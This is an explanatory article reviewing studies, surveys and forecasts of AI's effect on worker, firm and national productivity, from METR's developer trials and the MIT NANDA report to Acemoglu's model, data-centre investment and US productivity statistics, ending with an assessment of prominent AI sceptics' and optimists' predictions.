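One of the first large studies of AI and productivity looked at customer service, which was also the subject of Gartner's forecast. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 support agents at a large software company that gave some agents an AI assistant earlier than others. Agents with the assistant resolved 14–15% more problems per hour, according to the economist Alex Imas's review, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* Less experienced agents gained 30–35%, while highly skilled agents gained very little.

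In 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang published an experiment in which 444 professionals did writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT. That group worked faster by 0.8 standard deviations. If working speeds followed a bell curve, the typical ChatGPT user was faster than about 79% of the people without it. Judges who didn't know who had used ChatGPT rated the group's work 0.4 standard deviations higher.

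Both studies tested early AI systems on work that suited those systems. Another early study, of 758 management consultants, also included work beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants who used GPT-4 finished tasks within its abilities 25% faster than those without it. They were 19 percentage points less likely to get the other work right, apparently because they trusted wrong answers that sounded confident.

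### The programmers who were slower with AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers. The developers listed real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. They completed 246 tasks of about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models.

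Because the developers defined each task before the coin flip, AI could not change the amount of work that METR counted. Many other trials lack this protection. In three randomised trials with nearly 5,000 developers, those with an AI coding assistant completed 26% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to review). But a programmer can raise that number by splitting the same work into smaller pull requests.

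| | Change in time per task when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% (interval: +2% to +39%) |

The developers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards they believed it had saved them time. Forecasters had mostly underestimated AI's test scores and revenue, but here all three groups overestimated what it could do. The economists predicted that tasks would take 39% less time with AI, so the actual time was almost double their forecast.

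The result applies to a narrow group of developers. They knew their projects extremely well and worked to strict quality standards, and more than half had never used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that later models might speed up the same people on the same work.

### Why METR couldn't repeat the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, it estimates a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

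METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because the people who expected the most from AI avoided working without it. Some developers refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more people unwilling to give up AI. Some participants ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

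A few missing tasks can change the result a great deal. Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on the tasks that developers submit, and 50% on the tasks they hold back, which would take up a fifth of their working time without AI. The saving across all their work is then

$$0.8 \times 4\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 13.2\%$$

or more than three times what the trial would measure. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) makes deliberately generous assumptions about the missing developers and tasks and arrives at a speed-up of about 20%, which its author does not offer as a best guess.

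### Coding agents at Microsoft

In early 2026, Microsoft let many of its engineers use two newer coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied engineers who used either tool in the week of 5 January. They used the output of colleagues who never used the agents to estimate what these engineers would have produced without them. By the end of April, the users had merged 24% more pull requests than estimated, with a 95% interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance.

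Engineers chose whether to use the agents, so those who did might have sped up without them. Murphy-Hill and colleagues tested for this by pretending that the rollout had begun in October 2025, and found no gain. That makes it unlikely that the users were already speeding up more than other engineers, but something else could have changed for them in January. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub.

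A bigger problem is that merged pull requests measure how much code engineers finish, not how much that code is worth. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes records that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output.

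Subtracting these percentages from one another wouldn't give the net gain. Suppose a team produces 20% more code, while code review, which used to take 5% of its hours, takes 60% longer. The extra review takes only 3% of the team's hours, so the team is still well ahead. But if one of the new bugs shuts down a customer's payment system, it could cost more than all the extra code is worth.

### How a 30% saving becomes 3%

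Even a reliable gain on one task shrinks when it is averaged over a working week. Take an accountant who works 40 hours a week and spends 10% of them, or four hours, writing reports. If AI cuts the writing time by 30%, the accountant saves 1.2 hours:

$$0.10 \times 0.30 = 0.03$$

That is 3% of the week. The firm gains only if the accountant, or the firm, puts those hours to use:

| What happens to the 1.2 hours | Effect on the firm |
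|---|---|
| The accountant does more client work, as valuable as the rest of the week's work | Output rises about 3.1% |
| Half goes to client work and half to polishing reports that were already good enough | Output rises about 1.5% |
| The firm cuts the accountant's paid hours | Output stays the same and output per hour rises about 3.1% |
| The accountant works more slowly | Nothing changes |

If a colleague has to spend half an hour checking the AI's drafts, the net saving falls from 1.2 hours to 0.7, or less than 2% of one person's week. The average saving across the firm is smaller if only some of its staff do this kind of work. If two in every five employees are accountants and each saves 3% of their hours, the firm saves 1.2% of its total hours. The firm must also pay for the AI, and the faster work may still have to wait for work that AI doesn't speed up.

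*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reports on a survey of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces. They worked in 11 occupations that AI chatbots were likely to affect early, including accounting, teaching and software development. The workers' own estimates put the average time saving at 3%, almost the same as in the example.

The two economists then linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's launch. The newer version of the paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), finds no average effect on earnings or recorded hours by the end of 2024, and rules out effects larger than 2%. It finds no effect even among daily users, or at workplaces that provided chatbots and training.

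The Danish study, which many people have cited as evidence that AI did nothing for productivity, did not measure what firms produced. Its data on firms' finances stopped in 2022. If every firm had got 3% more work from the same staff for the same pay, earnings and hours would look exactly as they do. Some 85% of chatbot users said they put the time they saved into other tasks at work, so most of it probably did not go on longer breaks, but the value of those tasks is unknown. The records also end before coding agents became common.

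### What executives say about their own firms

Yotzov and colleagues also asked the nearly 6,000 executives in their four-country survey how AI had affected their firms' productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years. The executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026.

| | Past three years | Next three years |
|---|---|---|
| Executives who see no effect on productivity | 89% | 60% |
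| Average effect on productivity | +0.29% | +1.4% |
| Executives who see no effect on employment | Over 90% | 63% |
| Average effect on employment | About zero | −0.7% |

American executives expected the largest productivity gain over the three years to around the end of 2028, at 2.3%. British executives expected 1.9%, and German and Australian executives expected 0.9%. These forecasts have been rising. In early 2025, British executives had expected 1.5% over the following three years.

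The averages are rough because executives chose from five answers, ranging from a large negative effect to a large positive one. To turn the answers into percentages, Yotzov and colleagues counted every gain below 5% as 2.5% and every gain above 5% as 7.5%. Only 12% of executives expected a gain above 5%, but they account for more than half of the 1.4% average. If those executives expected gains of 15%, the average would be about 2.3%.

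The survey may also have missed very small gains. An executive whose firm had become 0.5% more productive could easily have answered that AI had no effect. If every firm in the 89% had gained 0.5%, the average gain so far would be about 0.7%, more than twice the reported figure.

Yotzov and colleagues argue that these executives are well informed, because their past forecasts of sales and employment tracked what later happened. But firms that expected 10 percentage points more sales growth than others grew only about 5 points more. Judging AI's effect is also harder than forecasting sales, because an executive can check a sales forecast against the accounts a year later but cannot observe what the firm would have sold without AI.

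People who do technical work report much larger effects. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast. METR also asked in several ways how much AI had increased the value of their work, and the median estimates were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR had expected this difference because people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have bothered to do. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needs one.

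There are good reasons to doubt even the lower figures. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of tenfold or more, and METR concluded that the two whose public work it could examine had both overstated their gains. The median respondent recalled producing 1.3 times as much value with AI in March 2025, when developers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI but believed they were working faster. The survey respondents were not the developers in that trial. METR recruited many of them through its own contacts and social media, so they may be unusually keen on AI.

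Programmers and chief executives probably have different biases when they report AI's effects. Programmers notice how quickly code appears but may forget the time they spend correcting it. Chief executives see the company's total sales, in which a 1% improvement is easy to miss, and may not know which employees use AI.

### How 5% of companies became "95% failure"

In August 2025, the press widely reported a much more pessimistic figure. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from MIT's NANDA project, stated that "95% of organizations are getting zero return" on generative AI. Fortune (2025) described nearly all company pilots as "stuck at the starting line," and the claim unsettled stock investors.

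The 95% comes from a chart of how far organisations had got with AI tools built for a particular task. It shows that 60% had investigated such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had succeeded. As Wiblin (2026) points out, 80% of the organisations had therefore never tried a pilot, and the report counted them among the failures. Of those that did run one, a quarter succeeded:

$$\frac{5\%}{20\%} = 25\%$$

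The same chart shows far better results for general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Half of the organisations had piloted one and 40% had successfully implemented one, a success rate of about 80%. Challapally and colleagues left these results out of the headline because they thought chatbots mainly helped individuals and did little for profits.

The report also defines success inconsistently. In the text beside the chart, a tool succeeds if users or executives say it caused a "marked and sustained" improvement in productivity or profit. The summary treats the same 5% as the share of organisations whose tools reached production. According to the appendix, a tool must be used beyond the pilot stage with measurable results, and the researchers measured returns six months after the pilot. A tool that was useful but broke even, or that took a year to pay off, could fail the strictest of these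 tests, and it would be wrong to call that "zero return".

The report rests on a small sample of interviews with 52 organisations, 153 survey responses from people at four industry conferences, and a review of more than 300 public AI projects. Fortune gave larger figures of 150 interviews and 350 survey responses. Wiblin infers that the 5% comes from the interviews alone, in which case it represents two or three organisations. Even if the sample were random, three successes out of 52 would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 16%.

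That uncertainty also weakens Wiblin's corrected figure. A 25% success rate among about ten organisations with pilots is no more reliable than the original 5%, and is consistent with AI pilots usually failing or with about half of them succeeding. Wiblin overstates the result when he says that a quarter of the projects quickly turned a profit, because the report's definition of success included projects that only improved productivity.

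The report recommends AI agents that learn and remember, and names NANDA's own technology as part of the answer. Wiblin notes that all four authors were developing or selling such systems. A second article in Fortune (2025) also raised the possible conflict of interest, but reported no sign that NANDA had skewed the results.

### Where researchers do find gains

Some firm-level studies find small gains, though larger than those in the four-country survey. Salomé Baslandze and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 financial executives. Imas reports that their answers implied AI had raised revenue per worker in 2025 by about 0.8% in finance and high-skill services, and by about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The executives expected these gains to roughly double in 2026. Even the 0.4% gain in one year is larger than the 0.29% that executives in Yotzov and colleagues'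 survey reported over three years.

The financial executives believed AI had helped considerably more than their revenue figures implied. Baslandze and colleagues think the extra gains may take time to show up in sales. The executives may instead be overestimating AI's benefits, as METR's developers did. Revenue for 2026 should help show which explanation is right.

Experiments that measure sales directly avoid the problem of self-reports. Lu Fang and colleagues ran seven field experiments in retail between autumn 2023 and summer 2024. A customer-service chatbot raised sales by 16%, while AI-written product descriptions raised them by about 2%. If the retailer's staff numbers stay the same, higher sales mean more output per worker. But some of the extra sales may have come from competitors, whose productivity could have fallen as a result.

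A trial in Kenya measured the results of whole businesses. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 small-business owners a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp and the others an ordinary business guide. After five months, they found no significant average effect on revenue or profit. Businesses doing well before the trial improved by about 15%, but those doing badly got 8–10% worse. In the customer-support study, the assistant had helped weaker workers most, perhaps because it drew on answers that had already worked with the company's customers. The Kenyan owners had to judge for themselves which advice suited their business.

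## Why has AI barely moved national productivity and growth?

Gains as small as those most executives report at their own firms would add very little to a whole country's productivity. Economists began forecasting the national effect soon after ChatGPT's launch, and their forecasts vary widely. Haskel and Corrado, economists who study productivity measurement, cite ten-year forecasts in which AI adds between 0.12 and 3.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. After a decade, output per hour would be about 1% higher than without AI under the lowest forecast and about 40% higher under the highest.

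The 3.5 figure is a 2023 estimate from the consultancy McKinsey that covers every kind of automation. McKinsey's range for generative AI alone was 0.1 to 0.6 points a year. The same year, Goldman Sachs economists estimated that generative AI could raise US labour productivity growth by just under 1.5 points a year for ten years, starting after most businesses have adopted AI. That October, the bank forecast that AI would add 0.1 points to US economic growth in 2027 and 0.4 points in 2034, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023).

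Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used two methods to estimate how much AI would add to annual productivity growth. They got 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points by assuming that AI would raise productivity as much as earlier technological revolutions did. When they applied Daron Acemoglu's task-by-task method with their own inputs, the range was much wider, from 0.07 to 1.24 points, with a median of 0.68.

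The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also starts from Acemoglu's method, but adds a timetable based on how quickly businesses adopted earlier technologies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) paper *Miracle or Myth* combines task-level gains with likely adoption rates and trade between industries. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), whose forecasts the US Congress uses for its budgets, included an AI effect in its forecasts in February 2026, according to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*.

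| Forecast | Points AI adds to growth each year | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, all automation | Up to 3.5 | Labour productivity |
| Goldman Sachs, after wide adoption | Just under 1.5 | Labour productivity |
| Aghion and Bunel, from past revolutions | 0.8 to 1.3 | Productivity |
| *Miracle or Myth* | 0.4 to 0.9 | Labour productivity |
| *Miracle or Myth* | 0.25 to 0.6 | TFP |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, to 2035 | About 0.15 | TFP |
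| CBO, to 2036 | 0.1 | TFP |
| Acemoglu | 0.12 | Labour productivity |
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | TFP |

### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu's 2024 paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, is the easiest forecast to take apart, because its main result is the product of two numbers:

$$\underbrace{4.6\%}_{\text{share of output in affected tasks}} \times \underbrace{14.4\%}_{\text{average cost saving}} \approx 0.66\%$$

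Suppose an economy produces $100 of goods and services, $4.60 of which comes from tasks that AI makes cheaper. If AI cuts the cost of those tasks by 14.4%, it frees 66 cents' worth of labour and equipment to produce something else. The economy's TFP, or how much it produces from the same resources, then rises by 0.66%. In Acemoglu's estimate, this gain takes ten years.

Acemoglu estimated that AI could help with tasks making up about 20% of output, and that using it would be worth the cost within ten years for 23% of those, or about 4.6% of output. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, because nobody had a comparable figure for language models.

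$$20\% \times 23\% \approx 4.6\% \qquad\qquad 27\% \times 53.5\% \approx 14.4\%$$

The 27% is the average labour saving in two experiments, which found savings of 14% for the customer-support agents and 40% for the professionals who wrote with ChatGPT. Labour is about 53.5% of the cost of the affected tasks, so the saving on total cost is smaller. Acemoglu thought even 0.66% was probably too high, because the experiments used tasks that are easy to learn and check. Allowing for harder tasks lowered his estimate to 0.53%.

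Small changes to these inputs multiply together. The table below replaces them with higher values, one at a time and then all at once.

| Change | Share of output affected | Cost saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| AI can help with 40% of output, up from 20% | 9.2% | 14.4% | 1.3% |
| It is worth using for 80% of those tasks, up from 23% | 16% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
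| It saves 40% of the labour, up from 27% | 4.6% | 21.4% | 1.0% |
| All three | 32% | 21.4% | 6.8% |

The last row is ten times Acemoglu's figure and close to Aghion and Bunel's median. None of its inputs is absurd. Penn Wharton assumes that 40% of labour income is exposed to AI, and the writing experiment also measured a saving of 40%. The 80% share of tasks worth handing to AI is only a guess, but that share should rise as computing gets cheaper, and it matters more than either of the other two inputs.

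Goldman's estimate requires much larger time savings than the 3% of working time that Danish chatbot users said they saved. If AI halved the time that a quarter of all work takes, firms could produce the same output with 12.5% fewer hours. Output per hour would then rise by about 14%, or 1.3 points a year for ten years.

Critics also object to what the formula leaves out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that the formula is presented as covering AI's whole effect on the economy but excludes the most important channels, above all faster research. If AI helps chemists find a better battery, the benefit is far greater than the savings on their labor. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) gives this objection some support, since the gains that executives reported seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand rather than lower costs. But the firms may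 have taken some of that demand from competitors, in which case the country gained less than they did.

### How a very large investment adds little to GDP

AI can also raise gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces, through data centre construction. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Harvard economist Furman (2026) estimates that the US is spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them. Of that, about 1.3% of GDP is above the 2015 to 2022 trend. Yet he finds that the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026.

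The difference is almost entirely imports. Statisticians add up GDP from what people spend:

$$\text{GDP} = \text{consumption} + \text{investment} + \text{government spending} + \text{exports} - \text{imports}$$

Say a company builds a $10 billion data centre in Texas, using $7.5 billion of servers from Taiwan and $2.5 billion of American labour and materials. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports rise by $7.5 billion, so GDP rises by $2.5 billion. Statisticians subtract the servers because the investment figure includes them even though they were made abroad, not because importing them reduced American production.

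Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending goes on imports: close to 90% for computers, 80% for communications equipment and about 10% for construction. A quarter of 1.3% is about 0.3%:

$$1.3\% \times (1 - 0.75) \approx 0.3\%$$

The import share is uncertain. Furman thinks it could be higher than 75%. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve put it at about half, according to a summary by 金融界. Half of 1.3% would be about 0.65%. Their estimate may also cover other spending, such as power equipment, so the two shares aren't strictly comparable.

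Furman estimated the indirect effects by running the extra spending through FRB/US, a model that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting. Builders and suppliers spend their extra income, which raises GDP further, but the Fed responds to the stronger economy by raising interest rates, which lowers spending on things like housing. In the model, these effects nearly cancel out.

The stock market boom has raised GDP about as much as the buildings have, because shareholders who feel richer spend more. When Furman includes this spending, the total effect on GDP doubles to about 0.6%, with unemployment about 0.3 points lower. That 0.6% is an increase in the level of GDP built up since mid-2024, a little more than two years, so it added less than 0.3 points a year to growth.

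Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If the extra spending levels off at 1.6% of GDP, which Furman expects it to reach by the end of 2026, GDP at the end of 2028 will be about 0.45% higher than it would have been without the buildout. If the spending instead grows by another half a percent of GDP every year, GDP will be about 0.7% higher. If the buildout ends and the AI stock gains disappear, growth in the model is about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second, well short of a recession. Furman cautions that this is the result of one model.

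None of these figures includes gains from using AI. So far, the boom has mostly added to demand in an economy that was already near full employment. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said in November that the buildout was pushing up inflation and that productivity gains might lower it only "in the future", according to Schneider's *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'* (2026). AI investment has grown, but Furman reports that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. AI isn't necessarily the cause of that fall.

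### How AI could still be 92% of growth

Figures that Furman published in September 2025 seem to contradict all this. Investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4% of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth, and without it, GDP would have grown 0.1% a year. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%* (Lichtenberg, 2025) and many others reported these figures.

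Both figures can be right because the 92% doesn't subtract imports. Imagine that GDP rises by $10 billion in the following way:

| Part of GDP | Change |
|---|---|
| Investment in computers and software | +$9.2 billion |
| Imports of that equipment | −$6.9 billion |
| Everything else | +$7.7 billion |
| GDP | +$10 billion |

Investment in computers and software makes up 92% of the increase, but it contributes $2.3 billion, or 23%, once the imported equipment is subtracted. The imported share is probably lower in the real economy than in this example, because the category includes a lot of American software. Much of that software has little to do with AI, which is another reason not to treat 92% as AI's share of growth.

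The same AI investment would also have made up a much smaller share of growth in a year when consumers and other businesses were spending freely. Furman warned at the time that the economy would probably still have grown without the boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower. Very roughly, the extra growth elsewhere might have replaced about half of what AI contributed.

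*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) estimates the buildout's effect on GDP growth in each quarter, after subtracting imports. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* reports these estimates for two quarters, in percentage points of annualised growth.

| | Last quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related investment | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Net imports of computers and parts | −0.61 | −0.45 |
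| Contribution to growth | 0.14 | 0.73 |

Soto and colleagues estimate that AI-related investment contributed about a third of the quarter's 2.1% growth in early 2026, much more than Furman's simulation suggests. Their estimate is higher partly because they count all investment in software and power facilities, including what firms would have bought without AI, and leave out the effect of higher interest rates on other spending. The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so every estimate depends on which categories the economist chooses.

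### Is AI already raising productivity?

Productivity growth has been strong. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that US output per hour, excluding farms, rose 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. It has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. In the third quarter alone it rose at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020.

The optimists' best evidence comes from the industries that use AI most. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per hour in the information sector has risen unusually fast since generative AI arrived and has far outpaced the rest of the economy. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, found in their main model that AI raises productivity and reduces the inputs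 an industry needs, but the result was less robust in other versions of the model.

Fast growth in the information sector may partly come from making AI rather than using it. AI developers' sales are already a noticeable part of the software industry's output, and they have grown far faster than the developers' staff. The sector is also too small to raise national productivity growth much by itself. If it produced 5% of national output and its productivity growth rose by four percentage points, the national rate would rise by about 0.2 points.

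Soto and colleagues grouped industries by how much of their work AI might affect. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes information, finance and professional services. But it was already growing faster there before generative AI, and the gap between the groups has not clearly widened. Goldman Sachs made one of the most optimistic forecasts of 2023. In March 2026, it found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, though it found gains of about 30% in two specific uses, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*.

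Carollo and colleagues conclude that the rise in productivity growth mostly began before businesses were using generative AI and probably has other causes. They still expect AI to have large, lasting effects eventually. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, so it doesn't cover the strong third quarter.

### The business-cycle explanation

Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, makes the most detailed case against an AI productivity boom in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. By his figures, labour productivity growth rose from 1.3% a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4% since 2022. Output grew about as fast as before, while annual labour growth was about 1.3 percentage points lower.

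Luck attributes this to labour hoarding. During 2020 and 2021, many firms kept more workers than they needed because they expected demand to recover. Suppose a warehouse needs 90 people but keeps 100. When ten of them leave and the firm doesn't replace them, output per worker rises by 11%, a one-time gain that requires no new technology.

Luck tested this explanation against AI by comparing industries. The industries that had kept the most surplus workers through 2021 later had the sharpest slowdown in hours. None of six measures of exposure to AI, including one based on about two million real conversations with Claude, predicted where hours slowed or where productivity growth sped up.

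The industry figures end in 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, so they can't rule out a later effect from AI. But they make it unlikely that AI caused the first two years of the pickup.

Luck also compares the present with the internet boom. From 1995 to 2000, output grew about 5% a year, well above its usual 3%, and productivity rose with it. After the 2008 financial crisis, productivity rose because hours fell faster than output, and Luck thinks the current figures look more like that period. The newest BLS data weaken the comparison with the post-2008 period a little. In the third quarter of 2026, output rose at an annual rate of 4.9% while hours stayed the same, so the whole productivity gain came from higher output. Over the full year, though, output grew only 2.6%.

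Another adjustment, for the business cycle, leaves almost no productivity gain. When demand is strong, firms run their machines for longer and staff work harder, which raises output without better technology. Luck reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's TFP series, which removes this effect, grew just 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew about 2.5%.

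That comparison is less damning than it looks because it uses two different measures. If data centres raise output per hour only by giving each worker more computing power, much of the gain will be attributed to extra capital rather than to TFP. But most of the optimistic forecasts also include a rise in TFP from AI, and this series shows no sign of one so far.

Luck warns that the US government might have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years if the productivity pickup proves temporary. Very little of that sum depends on AI. The CBO credits AI with 0.1 points of TFP growth a year, and Luck cites a CBO analysis in which losing 0.1 points of productivity growth would add roughly $300 billion to deficits.

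In November, Furman thought AI was beginning to raise productivity slightly, but called the signs "debatable and not large". That seems fair. The surge in the information sector and the latest national figures are consistent with an early AI effect, but other causes better explain the older and larger part of the pickup.

### Which forecasts are on track?

If AI caused the entire increase in productivity growth, from about 1.3% a year to 2.4%, it would be adding 1.1 percentage points a year. This generous upper limit is enough to test the highest forecasts.

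| Forecast | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| McKinsey's 3.5 points a year | Far behind, if the gains were meant to build evenly |
| Aghion and Bunel's 0.8 to 1.3 points | Probably behind, but the gains could come late in the decade |
| Goldman's 1.5 points | Too early, because its ten years start after wide adoption |
| Goldman's timetable | Too early, because its first dated effect is for 2027 |
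| *Miracle or Myth*, 0.4 to 0.9 points | Possible at the lower end, but not visible |
| Penn Wharton, CBO and Acemoglu | Consistent with the data, but too small to detect |

McKinsey's top figure can be right so far only if productivity would have fallen by about 1% a year without AI. Aghion and Bunel's range can be right only if AI explains most or all of the pickup, which is unlikely given the timing and the industry evidence. Goldman's forecasters, by contrast, never expected a visible effect by now. Penn Wharton projects that TFP will be 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075, with the fastest gains in the early 2030s.

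Weak national productivity figures support the low forecasts less than they seem to, because the figures would look much the same whether AI were having no effect or several times the effect Acemoglu expected. BLS revised its estimate of third-quarter productivity growth from an annual rate of 3.6% to 4.9%. That raised the level of productivity by about 0.3%, nearly three years' worth of the gain in Acemoglu's forecast. The 0.1 points Goldman forecasts for 2027 will be just as hard to detect.

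Acemoglu's inputs are easier to check than the result, and one of them already looks low. The forecast was that within ten years AI would profitably affect tasks making up 4.6% of output. By the second quarter of 2026, American workers were using generative AI in 6.3% of their working hours. If AI cut costs by Acemoglu's 14.4% in all of that work, the gain would be

$$6.3\% \times 14.4\% \approx 0.9\%$$

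which is more than the forecast for the whole decade. The comparison is rough. People may use AI in an hour without saving anything, as METR's programmers did, and an hour of work isn't a fixed share of output. But use is still growing, so Acemoglu's forecast will probably turn out too low unless the average saving is much smaller than in the early experiments. Over three and a half years, a gain of 0.9% comes to about a quarter of a point a year, which is easy to miss in national data.

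Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the customer-support study, has bet the economist Robert Gordon $400 that US productivity outside farming will grow by an average of more than 1.8% a year from 2020 to 2029. In Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025), he calls it "more of a reputational bet". Growth has averaged 2.3% for nearly seven years, so Gordon can win only if it averages less than about 0.8% a year for the rest of the decade. Settling the bet doesn't require working out what AI caused, so Brynjolfsson could win even if AI contributed almost nothing.

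## What did the best-known sceptics and optimists get right and wrong?

Brynjolfsson and Gordon's bet has a specific number and date, so it will be easy to settle. The most famous AI forecasts are seldom that exact, but several include predictions for dates that have passed.

Among the sceptics, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus publishes yearly predictions and has argued since 2022 that making language models bigger would stop producing worthwhile improvements. Ed Zitron calls AI a financial bubble in his newsletter, *Where's Your Ed At*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy because organisations are slow to rearrange their work around a new technology.

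Among the optimists, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. In early 2025, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, made short forecasts about AI at work. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might take over its own development during 2027.

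The optimists' forecasts of AI's abilities, its sales and company spending on it were closer than the sceptics', but the sceptics were closer on AI's effects on work and output. There were exceptions: Marcus was right in several disputes about AI's abilities, and even the optimists mostly forecast sales too low.

### What AI could do

In the summer of 2024, Zitron wrote that generative AI was "peaking, if it hasn't already peaked" and could do little more than it already did. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026) replies that progress then sped up, and that GPT-4's level of performance now costs about a thousandth of what it did. Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* quotes a January 2026 remark in which Zitron still called the models "basically the same as they were a year ago", although the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had risen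 from 55% to 80.9% over the previous year.

Marcus made narrower claims and did much better. At the start of 2025, his *Review of past predictions* listed 25 predictions for the year, 17 of them with high confidence. He was sure that nobody would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at nearly any mental task, and that models would still state falsehoods with confidence. He expected AI agents to be "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases". A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct.

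Most of them came true. He was right about AGI, and Elon Musk, who had guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, was wrong. But nine of the 17 were predictions that something would continue, such as copyright lawsuits or OpenAI's habit of showing products long before releasing them, which is usually a safe guess over a single year.

The count also leaves out the eight predictions Marcus was less sure of. In one, he wrote that 2025 "could well be the year" when AI companies' valuations started to fall. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in April to $500 billion in October, according to the AI Futures Project.

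Marcus fared worse when he ruled something out. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict AI's recent progress in mathematics. Todd reports that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Fourteen months later AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Flaws in today's models often last another year, so predicting that a flaw will last that long is much safer than predicting that AI will never overcome it.

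The AI Futures Project has graded its *AI 2027* scenario by comparing the pace of real events with the pace it predicted. If a milestone comes 12 months into the scenario but takes 16 months in reality, the pace is 75%. In February 2026 the group put the overall pace at about 65%, and in August it raised the estimate to 70–90%.

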